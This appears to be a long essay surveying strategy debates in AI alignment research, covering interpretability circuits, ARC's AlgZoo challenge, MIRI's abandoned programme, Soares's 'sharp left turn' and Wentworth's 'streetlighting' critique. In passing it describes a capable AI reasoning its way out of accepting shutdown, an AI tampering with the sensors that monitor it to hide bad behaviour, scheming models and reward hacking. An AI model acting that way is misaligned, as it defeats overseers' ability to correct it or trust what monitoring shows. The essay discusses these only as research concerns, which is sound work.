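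The researchers found 26 attention heads that do roughly this. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers kept these heads running and froze the other heads at their average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, recovering 87% of the performance.

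They then tried a harder test. If the circuit *C* really contains everything that the model *M* uses for the task, removing any group of heads *K* from both should have the same effect:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*

Here *F* is the same score as before. The circuit passed when the researchers chose *K* at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging groups, they found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original score. When they disabled all the main heads that copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their account also covered only attention, leaving out the MLP layers, which do much of a model's other processing. Yet the model could not do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP layer except the first.

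Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid this tangle by training small models that would be easier to understand. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

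The team tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed level. The procedure froze the rest of the model at its average values over all the training data. This is somewhat stricter than the 2022 test, which used averages over similar sentences. Those averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, so the disabled parts can still help, whereas averages over all kinds of code preserve much less.

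One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Across the tasks, disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

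Gao describes these circuits as orders of magnitude simpler than the 2022 one. They need about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas each of the 26 heads in the 2022 circuit has 64 channels. But the model, the task and the unit of counting all changed between the studies, and matching quotation marks may be easier than keeping track of names. In a fairer comparison within the 2025 paper, the team applied the same procedure to sparse and ordinary models of similar ability and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Gao concedes that building new models makes the comparison with 2022 harder, though he expects the technique can be extended to existing models.

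The paper's best support for Gao's broader argument is a failure that the team predicted. In another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit works out how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so the signal gets weaker as the text gets longer:

signal ∝ open brackets / length of text

The researchers therefore expected the model to get long nested lists wrong, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues had also used their circuit to design sentences that raised GPT-2 small's error rate from under 1% to 23%, but they admitted that people could have found such sentences without the circuit. People could probably have found the problem with long lists without a circuit too. Even so, the researchers knew where to look because they had the circuit,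 and what they learned from a sparse model also held for ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model made the ordinary one much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

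The team would eventually like to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that the same patterns recur in larger systems. Gao's nearer-term goal is an interpretable GPT-1, and he thinks researchers would learn from building it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. A plan like this needs long commitment, because its early steps have little practical use by themselves.

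Gao acknowledged that connections picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes some headway on this, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. This is the kind of steady progress Gao's view predicts, although it brings the method no closer to frontier models.

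### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, but failed.

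The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. Each keeps a set of internal values *h*, which it updates with every new number *x*:

*h*(next) = ReLU(*A h* + *B x*)

*A* and *B* hold trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

ARC has an unusually exact idea of what it means to explain such a network. An explanation is an estimate of how often the network is right, reached by reasoning from its weights and not by running it on examples. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers. Its answer depends on the sign of one quantity:

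Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

The coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the two inputs fall in. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network's answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when its inputs are almost identical. The expected error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. Measuring it that precisely by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

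ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting to decide whether this counts as full understanding. The method counts, in bits, every fact the researchers had to check but couldn't explain, then adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once those facts are known. The total should be no larger than the amount of optimisation that went into the network. Here it is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about that much optimisation.

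Examining every region is infeasible for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for meaningful neurons and worked out roughly what five of the sixteen compute. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC then used the idea to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

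ARC didn't stop there and claim a success, as many interpretability researchers might have, because designing a network that does the task is different from explaining the one that training produced. Most of the other eleven neurons have denser connections, and the errors in each approximation become significant as the neurons get more complex. ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

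ARC has left open a public challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Random sampling means running the network on examples and counting its mistakes, so ARC's programme has a very simple baseline. ARC would consider matching it a major breakthrough. One intended use is estimating the probability of rare events that ordinary testing would seldom catch.

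Two readers have since made some progress on the challenge, though neither claimed to have solved it. One found that the activity of four neurons depends mainly on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The other found that the network represents positions in the list as points along a spiral. When asked to turn this finding into an estimate of accuracy, the second reader produced a further analysis but wasn't sure that it did what was asked.

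ARC points out that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should be able to understand AlgZoo first. This is awkward for Gao's critics because it shows that a method-led programme can set a test it could fail. But it also suggests that a day's work on a sparse circuit falls well short of full understanding in ARC's sense, which is awkward for Gao.

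### Whether anyone could hold a full explanation

One reader of Gao's essay argued that its goal of full understanding is out of reach if it means that some person can answer any question about an AI system, because the system has absorbed more of the world's detail than any person can hold. A person might be able to take a long time and study only the details relevant to one question, but they would still need to show that nothing elsewhere in the system undermines their answer. The reader used to be optimistic about settling for good arguments that fall short of proof. In practice, though, networks contain parts that compensate for damage and parts that work against the correct answer, which makes such arguments hard to trust. The reader also wondered why researchers who lower their aim that far should call their work ambitious.

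Wang and colleagues found both complications in their 2022 study, backup heads and also two heads that pushed against the correct name. The sparse circuits look better here, because disabling them did severe damage and no other part of the model seems to have fully taken over. But disabling an entire circuit is a blunter test than disabling one class of heads, so this is only mild evidence that sparse models are free of the problem.

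Gao regards full understanding as a big bet with big potential benefits, and doesn't claim that it is certain to be possible. His colleagues also accept in their paper that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. The sceptical reader likes most of the research programmes that Gao lists and thinks many of them are more likely than the alternatives to apply to future systems. So Gao and the reader disagree more about how to describe the goal than about what researchers should do next.

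Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2022 study, thinks that pragmatic researchers neglect how much of a network's computation is built up from simpler parts, and that ambitious research is very indirect and may be impossible. To combine the two aims, he has proposed training AI assistants whose only job is to interpret other models. He would train them on a task they can't do well without learning something about a network's insides, such as predicting what will happen when someone changes its activations.

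In an early version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. Researchers train the system on a large amount of web text, then adapt it into an assistant that answers people's questions. People can inspect the short list, and the assistant should improve with more data and computing power. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people do after reading its answers.

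This way, no person has to hold the whole explanation in their head, but people then have to trust the assistant. Rewarding it for correct predictions does little to teach it to distinguish an honest model from a scheming one if both behave the same way in the training data. Tasks that involve interfering with the model's internals would help, because the two might then respond differently. The proposal still relies on measurable tasks, as Google DeepMind insists, but Gao's debugging argument applies where no such task exists.

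### Years of promise without a payoff

Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2022 for measuring contributions to AI safety objectively, thinks mechanistic interpretability has had enough time to prove itself. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. An explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

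Sparse circuits partly address this, because each one explains a single behaviour and nobody has to summarise a whole model in a paragraph. The point about unusual cases remains, because when Gao and colleagues checked their string-closing circuit against the full range of training data, only some of its nodes kept a single meaning.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record. Their article in AI Frontiers lists techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that appeared to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one mechanism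 in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation became less accurate when they slightly changed the format of the questions. The list ends with sparse autoencoders, whose results on practical tasks had disappointed Google DeepMind's team. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been close to nonexistent and that the field should get fewer resources.

The examples weaken the case for long commitment less than they first appear to, though they are fair warnings against believing a tidy explanation too soon. Saliency maps, for instance, don't try to reverse-engineer anything. The list also describes a field that moved from one technique to the next, which someone like Gao could take as a sign of too little persistence. The article instead recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach that includes steering vectors and that Hendrycks himself works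 on.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining image classifiers to find one that beat the existing record. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for an alternative to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. These payoffs are real, but most made AI more capable, and they don't show that interpretability has made it safer, which is what Hendrycks wanted.

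Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is the most prominent defender of persistence. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a programme that Chris Olah began at Google and continued at OpenAI and Anthropic. Until 2020 it studied image models, where some neurons clearly represented things like wheels and cars. When the researchers turned to language models, neurons with several unrelated meanings slowed them for some time, until sparse autoencoders helped them find more than 30 million features in one commercial model. A team with a rule against long periods without results might have given up before then. Neural networks took decades to succeed, so a decade of slow progress doesn't show that a method will fail.

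The harder problem for Amodei is that a method worth decades of work may still be ready too late to help. In 2025, he bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he also thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. The low success rate in the company's 2026 test with a hidden motivation suggests that this goal is still some way off, though the result comes from one difficult case.

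### How MIRI judged its own programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, had to decide when to stop a research programme it began in 2017. The aim was to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't rely on the standard way of training neural networks. MIRI kept most of this work private, but it continued to publish some of its separate, better-known theoretical research on how agents reason.

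In December 2019, MIRI thought it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), published nine days later, described the result more mildly as less concrete progress than expected. A donor who read only the newsletter might not have realised how much confidence the leaders had lost.

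Soares couldn't tell whether the project had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If the execution was poor, another team should try again, and if the problem was hard, the same team might need more time. Only a faulty theory is a good reason to abandon the approach. After three years, the people who knew the work best still couldn't choose between these explanations, and because the work was private, few outsiders could help them.

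Gao's measures and ARC's challenge would have helped with part of this. A public test can show that a programme has stalled even while its leaders are still hopeful, and it lets outsiders try where the original team failed. But it may not show why the programme stalled. ARC knows exactly how far it is from explaining its 432-parameter network, but not whether it needs a new idea or more effort.

Time pressure was another reason MIRI stopped. Soares wrote that alignment researchers work under a deadline, so when progress is slow enough they do better to give up and try something else. Several people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. A team that expected AGI much later could have continued despite the same results.

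Some MIRI staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI was now less sure which approach was best, so it considered housing a more varied set of projects. Though disappointed, it was no more hopeful about other people's methods, and it expected its next directions to differ from the popular ones. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It decided to prioritise policy and public communication over research, while continuing to invest in a portfolio of research projects.

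## The case for starting from the hardest part of the problem

Soares was pessimistic about alignment because he worried that almost nobody was working on the parts of the problem that would decide the outcome. He saw alignment as a normal scientific problem, of a kind people have solved before. In 2022 he called it flatly false that he was pessimistic because he thought the problem was extraordinarily difficult.

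Some researchers object to both outcome-led and method-led research. They worry that people pick measurable tasks because they can make progress on them, or pick problems that suit a favourite method, whether or not the work will matter. These researchers would rather identify the hardest part of the problem and start there.

### What Soares means by the hard parts

Soares expects an AI system's capabilities to generalise, at some point, much further than its alignment. The system would become competent far outside the situations it trained in, perhaps enough to master physics or bioengineering, but the good behaviour it learned in training would break down. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

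His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them appetites for food and sex that served this end. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these appetites and invented contraception instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

Soares thinks the same thing will happen to AI because accurate beliefs and good planning help with almost every task. Many kinds of training therefore push a system towards the same general skills, but nothing comparable pushes it towards the goal its developers want. Greater skill may also undo earlier safety training. For example, a system that has learned to accept being shut down may work out that shutdown would keep it from achieving its goal.

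Two other difficulties are directing a very capable system at a goal its developers choose and making it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky combines these in a thought experiment about an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the strawberry takes great capability. If the system does this rather than something else, its developers have managed to direct it, and if it then stops, it is probably corrigible.

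Soares summarises this view more than he defends it. He concedes that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train their systems. Much of the disagreement below is about whether the sharp left turn will happen at all.

### Asking whether success would matter

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) goes through the field's research plans and asks whether each would solve the hardest part of the problem if it achieved everything its supporters hope for. Most of the essay is imaginary conversations with those supporters, and he warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them.

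One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that someone would first have to explain why truthfulness should survive the sharp left turn when other trained properties don't. He thought researchers couldn't yet make a very capable system reliably pursue even a simple physical goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, and truth is a far more complicated concept than diamond.

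Another plan was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which developers train a second system, the reporter, to reveal what the main system knows, including any thoughts of deception. Soares doubted that the reporter would keep up with the main system. The main system might gain abilities from its own reasoning rather than from training, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. It might also begin to think in concepts that the reporter can't interpret. A reporter that did keep up would need to be very capable, and developers would have to ensure that it stayed honest.

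Soares was more favourable to natural abstractions, John Wentworth's idea that the world determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise the concepts of even a very alien mind. He doubted the central hypothesis but approved of the research because success would solve a large part of the problem. He also supported interpretability, though he thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked after the sharp left turn, the system turned out to be easy to aim, and researchers understood it well enough to aim it. In 2022 he thought most interpretability researchers had much less ambitious goals.

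His reasoning separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

P(plan solves the hard part) = P(plan succeeds) × P(success solves the hard part)

Results on a measurable task are mostly evidence of how likely a research plan is to succeed. Soares first asks how likely that success is to help with the hardest part of the problem, and he loses interest when the chance is close to zero, however well the work is going. He accepts a low chance of success if enough people try different plans, much as a funder might back many long shots. He wrote that with about a hundred fairly uncorrelated plans like Wentworth's, he might start to think the odds were favourable.

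The second factor is also only an estimate, and it comes from the same theory used to identify the hard part. Someone who expects AI to keep gaining its abilities gradually through training would score many of these plans much higher.

### How easy problems come to dominate

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) tries to explain why so few people work on the hard parts of the problem. It opens with the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers use the term "streetlighting" for the equivalent mistake of working on easier problems instead of the hard parts.

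Wentworth's explanation rests mainly on selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

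Selection like this can quickly change which problems a field works on. Suppose that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Wentworth. His argument doesn't depend on anyone preferring easy problems or acting in bad faith.

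He thinks companies exert a similar pressure. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory seems most compatible with racing ahead.

Wentworth's third newcomer, Carol, illustrates what he calls flinching away. While working on ELK, she realises that a capable AI could hide all trace of its bad behaviour by tampering with the sensors people use to monitor it. Researchers would then lose the feedback they normally use to improve a method. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that the easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Most often, he says, she never thinks about it again because her friends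 treat her work as useful.

Carol's case is a problem for anyone who relies on proxy tasks. Carol got stuck because nobody has a trustworthy answer to score attempts against. When researchers plant a hidden goal in a model as a proxy task, they know the answer and can score every attempt to find it, so the task leaves out this difficulty.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and apologises to the researchers he is criticising. He also acknowledges that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The essay therefore shows how streetlighting could take over a field without establishing that it has.

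He wants to recruit different people. He blames the field's reliance on university clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These clubs mostly supply fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view lack the skill to see a way into the hard problems. He thinks that takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, though not necessarily the degree, since he has only an undergraduate one. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they get encouragement for progress on the hard problems.

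### Whether easier problems are a detour

A detailed reply to Wentworth defended much of what he calls streetlighting as a sensible way to prioritise problems by tractability, provided that researchers also consider relevance. Many supposed core problems aren't yet problems that anyone can work on. For example, "we have no idea what is going on inside these networks" is an observation that doesn't give researchers a specific task, such as editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. On this view, researchers make progress by developing methods that solve well-defined problems and will also be useful for aligning much more capable systems.

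Two of Carol's excuses are also standard ways of solving problems. Mathematicians often learn something about a problem by adding a simplifying assumption or solving an easier version first. Wentworth could reply that Carol never returns to the original problem, and the critic agrees that someone must eventually solve the hard version.

The same reply warned of the opposite mistake: persisting with a hard problem for years after the approach has stopped working. The critic guessed that this had done as much damage as streetlighting. Their example was decision theory, which they thought had once taken up perhaps 30% of alignment researchers' time. MIRI, the organisation most associated with hard problems, may have chosen decision theory partly because it could hire people to work on it, which would itself be partly streetlighting.

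The critic also did not expect physicists to fix the problem. Many people with physics doctorates already work on alignment, and they respond to publication and funding incentives like everyone else. The critic would rather change the incentives by paying researchers more when their results are hard for others to appreciate, and by rewarding plans that at least try to work for superintelligent systems. Changing the incentives fits Wentworth's own argument better than his remedy does, because funders who drop Alice for having nothing to show will also drop a physicist in her position.

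Another defender of working on easier problems pointed to the history of language models. ChatGPT was a refined version of GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, and so on back through a series of modest steps. Nobody could have gone straight to ChatGPT. If the hard parts of alignment need ideas far beyond what anyone has now, researchers have to begin with what they can do and keep checking whether the hard parts have become tractable. But each language model worked or failed in public, so its developers knew which steps to keep, whereas researchers who want to align a superintelligent system may not get that information until the system exists.

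### Ngo's quarrel with marginal gains

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to theories of change in a longer reply to Google DeepMind in December 2025. He was also sceptical of the team's emphasis on comparative advantage and on results within ten years. He thinks curiosity and a desire for deep truths often drive important scientific work.

He then wrote that large parts of the rest of the field no longer even aspired to solve misalignment and were pursuing small improvements or trying to persuade politicians. Older researchers who had given up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence at least knew what they had abandoned, but he feared that the next generation would give up on it without knowing it was possible to aim for.

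Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people believe marginal approaches can reduce the risk substantially. He argued that the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way, so anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed should generally favour them. He listed several kinds of work that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do. He conceded that researchers might not know beforehand that this work had succeeded.

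When pressed, Ngo clarified that Google DeepMind's interpretability work was not his main example of a field that had given up. He had merged two complaints under the word "marginalist". The first was that some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were mainly seeking political results. The second was that others were still trying, but as engineers looking for something that works rather than as scientists looking for principles. He wanted more scientific work, which he identified by whether it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whether people would know in advance if it had worked.

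This narrowed the disagreement a good deal. Ngo accepts that engineering may reduce the risk, but he thinks that would take luck, and he worries that engineering can also do harm. Shah thinks its expected benefit is clearly positive. He also notes that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people would call science, which makes it less surprising that most progress counts as engineering.

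Shah's point about incremental progress is strong where people can try again after a failure, but much weaker if Soares is right that alignment fails just as systems become too powerful to correct. Nobody in the exchange settled how many attempts developers will get, although the style of research each participant prefers depends heavily on the answer.

One participant thought that searching for principled approaches often generates more ideas than searching for the easiest partial fix. They suspected that alignment researchers had historically focused too much on principled approaches and might now be focusing on them too little. Shah broadly agreed that principled approaches were valuable, but didn't accept that the work Ngo disliked was just a collection of easy fixes.

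### Curiosity and the problems nobody notices

In a different reply, a commenter accepted Ngo's claim about curiosity but asked whether curiosity had also got humanity into trouble. For most of the history of AI, curious people built the systems that alignment researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field set that aim aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve measurable results. He admitted that it was easy to make history fit his theory after the fact.

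The reply relied partly on a distinction from Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while such a problem appears unsolved. They may deploy one despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Curious researchers who solve only legible problems could therefore remove the last reason for caution that these decision-makers can see. Dai adds that researchers and funders probably overlook illegible problems too, and that making one highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

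This gives people something useful to do about a hard problem before they have any idea how to solve it. Alice had nothing to show her funders after months on ELK, but a clear account of why she couldn't solve it would have counted as a result by Dai's standard.

### Ngo's retrospective

Ngo later gave a harsher account in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026). He argues that reasoning about impact helped alignment researchers justify advancing AI capabilities, the opposite of what they intended. The future could go so many ways that a motivated person can nearly always find one in which their preferred project helps.

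One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, a system that let OpenAI's models browse the internet. He recalls a colleague presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. By his account, OpenAI then built ChatGPT largely on WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. He also criticises the argument that faster progress now leaves less room for a dangerous jump later. People used it to defend speeding up whichever part of AI development they worked on, while assuming that some other bottleneck would limit overall progress.

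Ngo has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry and now calls for scientific research with high standards of integrity. He is enthusiastic about using agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, to align systems built from ordinary neural networks.

Much of this history comes from his own recollections, and others read it differently. One reader of an earlier part of his retrospective suggested that researchers had advanced capabilities more than alignment simply because capabilities were easier. That is close to Wentworth's explanation, but it doesn't show that another way of choosing projects would have gone better. Dai thought Ngo had underrated how bad people are at strategy in general, and pointed out that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. An early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely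 fun branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems now under development.

### Who decides which part is hardest

People who start from the hardest part judge progress mainly by argument. They ask whether a plan addresses the bottleneck, and they rely on people who understand the bottleneck to answer. This avoids having researchers chase a misleading score, but it works only if those experts are right about what the bottleneck is.

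People who favour starting from the hardest part of the problem don't agree on what it is. A critic of Wentworth observed that the lists of core problems Wentworth linked to were all different, and that Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, had published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. For example, Wentworth uses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as his model of a hard problem, but Soares thought the leading plan for solving it mostly assumed the hard part away. One of the plan's defenders found Soares's arguments about the difficulty too vague to be worth engaging with, and accepted that Soares might reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes of a solution. In 2026, *Returning to ARC*, a statement by the organisation's returning leader, described ARC's current agenda as an ambitious bet that "attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on".

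Wentworth's test is whether people can see footholds on a hard problem, as he believes many physicists can. But Bob also feels he is making progress, and Wentworth treats that feeling as a mistake. An outsider would need some way to tell real footholds from a mistaken feeling of progress. The separate community Wentworth proposes would make this harder, because its members would have less contact with people inclined to doubt them.

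Ngo, who is sympathetic to the search for deep principles, thinks Christiano correctly predicted that AI capabilities would rise much more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. This is a reason to be less confident in the intuitions behind the sharp left turn, though it doesn't refute the idea, because Soares places the turn at a level of capability that AI has not yet reached.

Soares thought that a better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and so could seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he couldn't specify those levels in advance, and hoped he would recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that remained aligned would change his mind, but that evidence would come too late to affect anyone's choice of research.

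He also named evidence that would not move him. He expected AI systems to do better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and thought this would create a false sense of security. In terms of probability, he was claiming that:

P(good scores | hard problem exists) ≈ P(good scores | no hard problem)

This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it must apply it to bad scores as well as good ones. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, bad scores are no evidence either. If they are slightly different, a rare failure can be strong evidence for the hard problem, but then every success must be weak evidence against it. Some people treated the erratic behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment was hard, but did not treat the better-behaved chatbots that followed as a sign that it might be easier. Soares wrote before Sydney's release, so this criticism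 applies to people who borrow his argument selectively and not to him.

The issue has become more pressing as models' measured behaviour has improved. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, although not by enough to match the higher stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Soares, by his own argument, has reason to discount the kind of improvement that seems to reassure others. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in expert opinion to uncertainty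 about how difficult the problem is.

Ngo now suggests that people should state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and be expected to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. A research programme can go further by finding a small problem that still contains the supposed difficulty. ARC's challenge to explain a 432-parameter network is one example, though a solution would mean less to someone who disagrees with ARC about what the hard part is.

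## The case for a portfolio of approaches

Researchers who want to start from the hardest part of alignment disagree about which part that is, and nobody has a test that would settle it. Supporters of a research portfolio think the field can manage without one for now by spreading its people and money over several views of the problem and seeing which hold up. This advice is for funders and others who influence the field as a whole.

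### Covering the assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that safety researchers are preparing for systems whose design, algorithms and objectives they don't know. Every research plan has to make assumptions about these, and some plans will turn out to be useless because their assumptions are wrong. If teams make different assumptions, it is more likely that at least one team is right.

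On this view, the field should diversify its assumptions as well as its techniques. A probe and a sparse autoencoder are different tools, but both depend on future systems representing things in ways that today's tools can detect. If they don't, both tools will probably fail.

The main assumption Krakovna discussed was about how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones. Someone who expects a close resemblance has good reason to run experiments on current systems. For example, if advanced AI is based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards, it will probably find cleverer versions of the tricks present systems use to get rewards without doing the task. Someone who expects little resemblance has more reason to derive safety properties from first principles. She thought researchers in industry tended to assume more similarity than those at MIRI. She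 also noted that this assumption is only loosely linked to the choice of method, since an experiment on a current system may teach something general even if later systems are different.

Her other assumptions concern solutions. Researchers can treat a problem more or less abstractly, define a concept such as harm directly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and plan for one unified system or for many separate parts that check one another. She looked for gaps along each of these lines. In 2017 almost all the work on reward hacking was abstract, so she wanted more experiments. Work on unwanted side effects had the opposite problem, because researchers were proposing ways to penalise side effects before anyone had precisely defined a side effect. Few people were working on systems made of many parts.

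Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Her example is MIRI, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. A funder could therefore support MIRI while thinking it was probably wrong. But this reasoning doesn't help the funder decide when to stop, since a programme that has produced nothing for years still covers the same assumptions.

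Someone also has to decide which assumptions are "reasonable" enough to fund, and the possibilities are endless. Krakovna's own list shows how hard this is. It includes several kinds of reinforcement learning but doesn't mention language models, which most alignment researchers now study. She did advise people to look out for unknown unknowns, but a funder who had filled every gap on her list would still have missed the most important one. Rejecting weak proposals and then choosing among the rest by lottery, an idea she mentions, might have helped a little, because a lottery sometimes funds work that no committee would have ranked first.

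### Specialists in a diversified field

Hendrycks and Woodside, who argued in 2022 for measuring contributions, also argued for diversification. They separated what a person should do from what the field should do. One person can master only so much, so it often makes sense for them to specialise in the approach with the highest expected value. But if everyone does this, and everyone's estimates are similar, the whole field ends up in a few areas.

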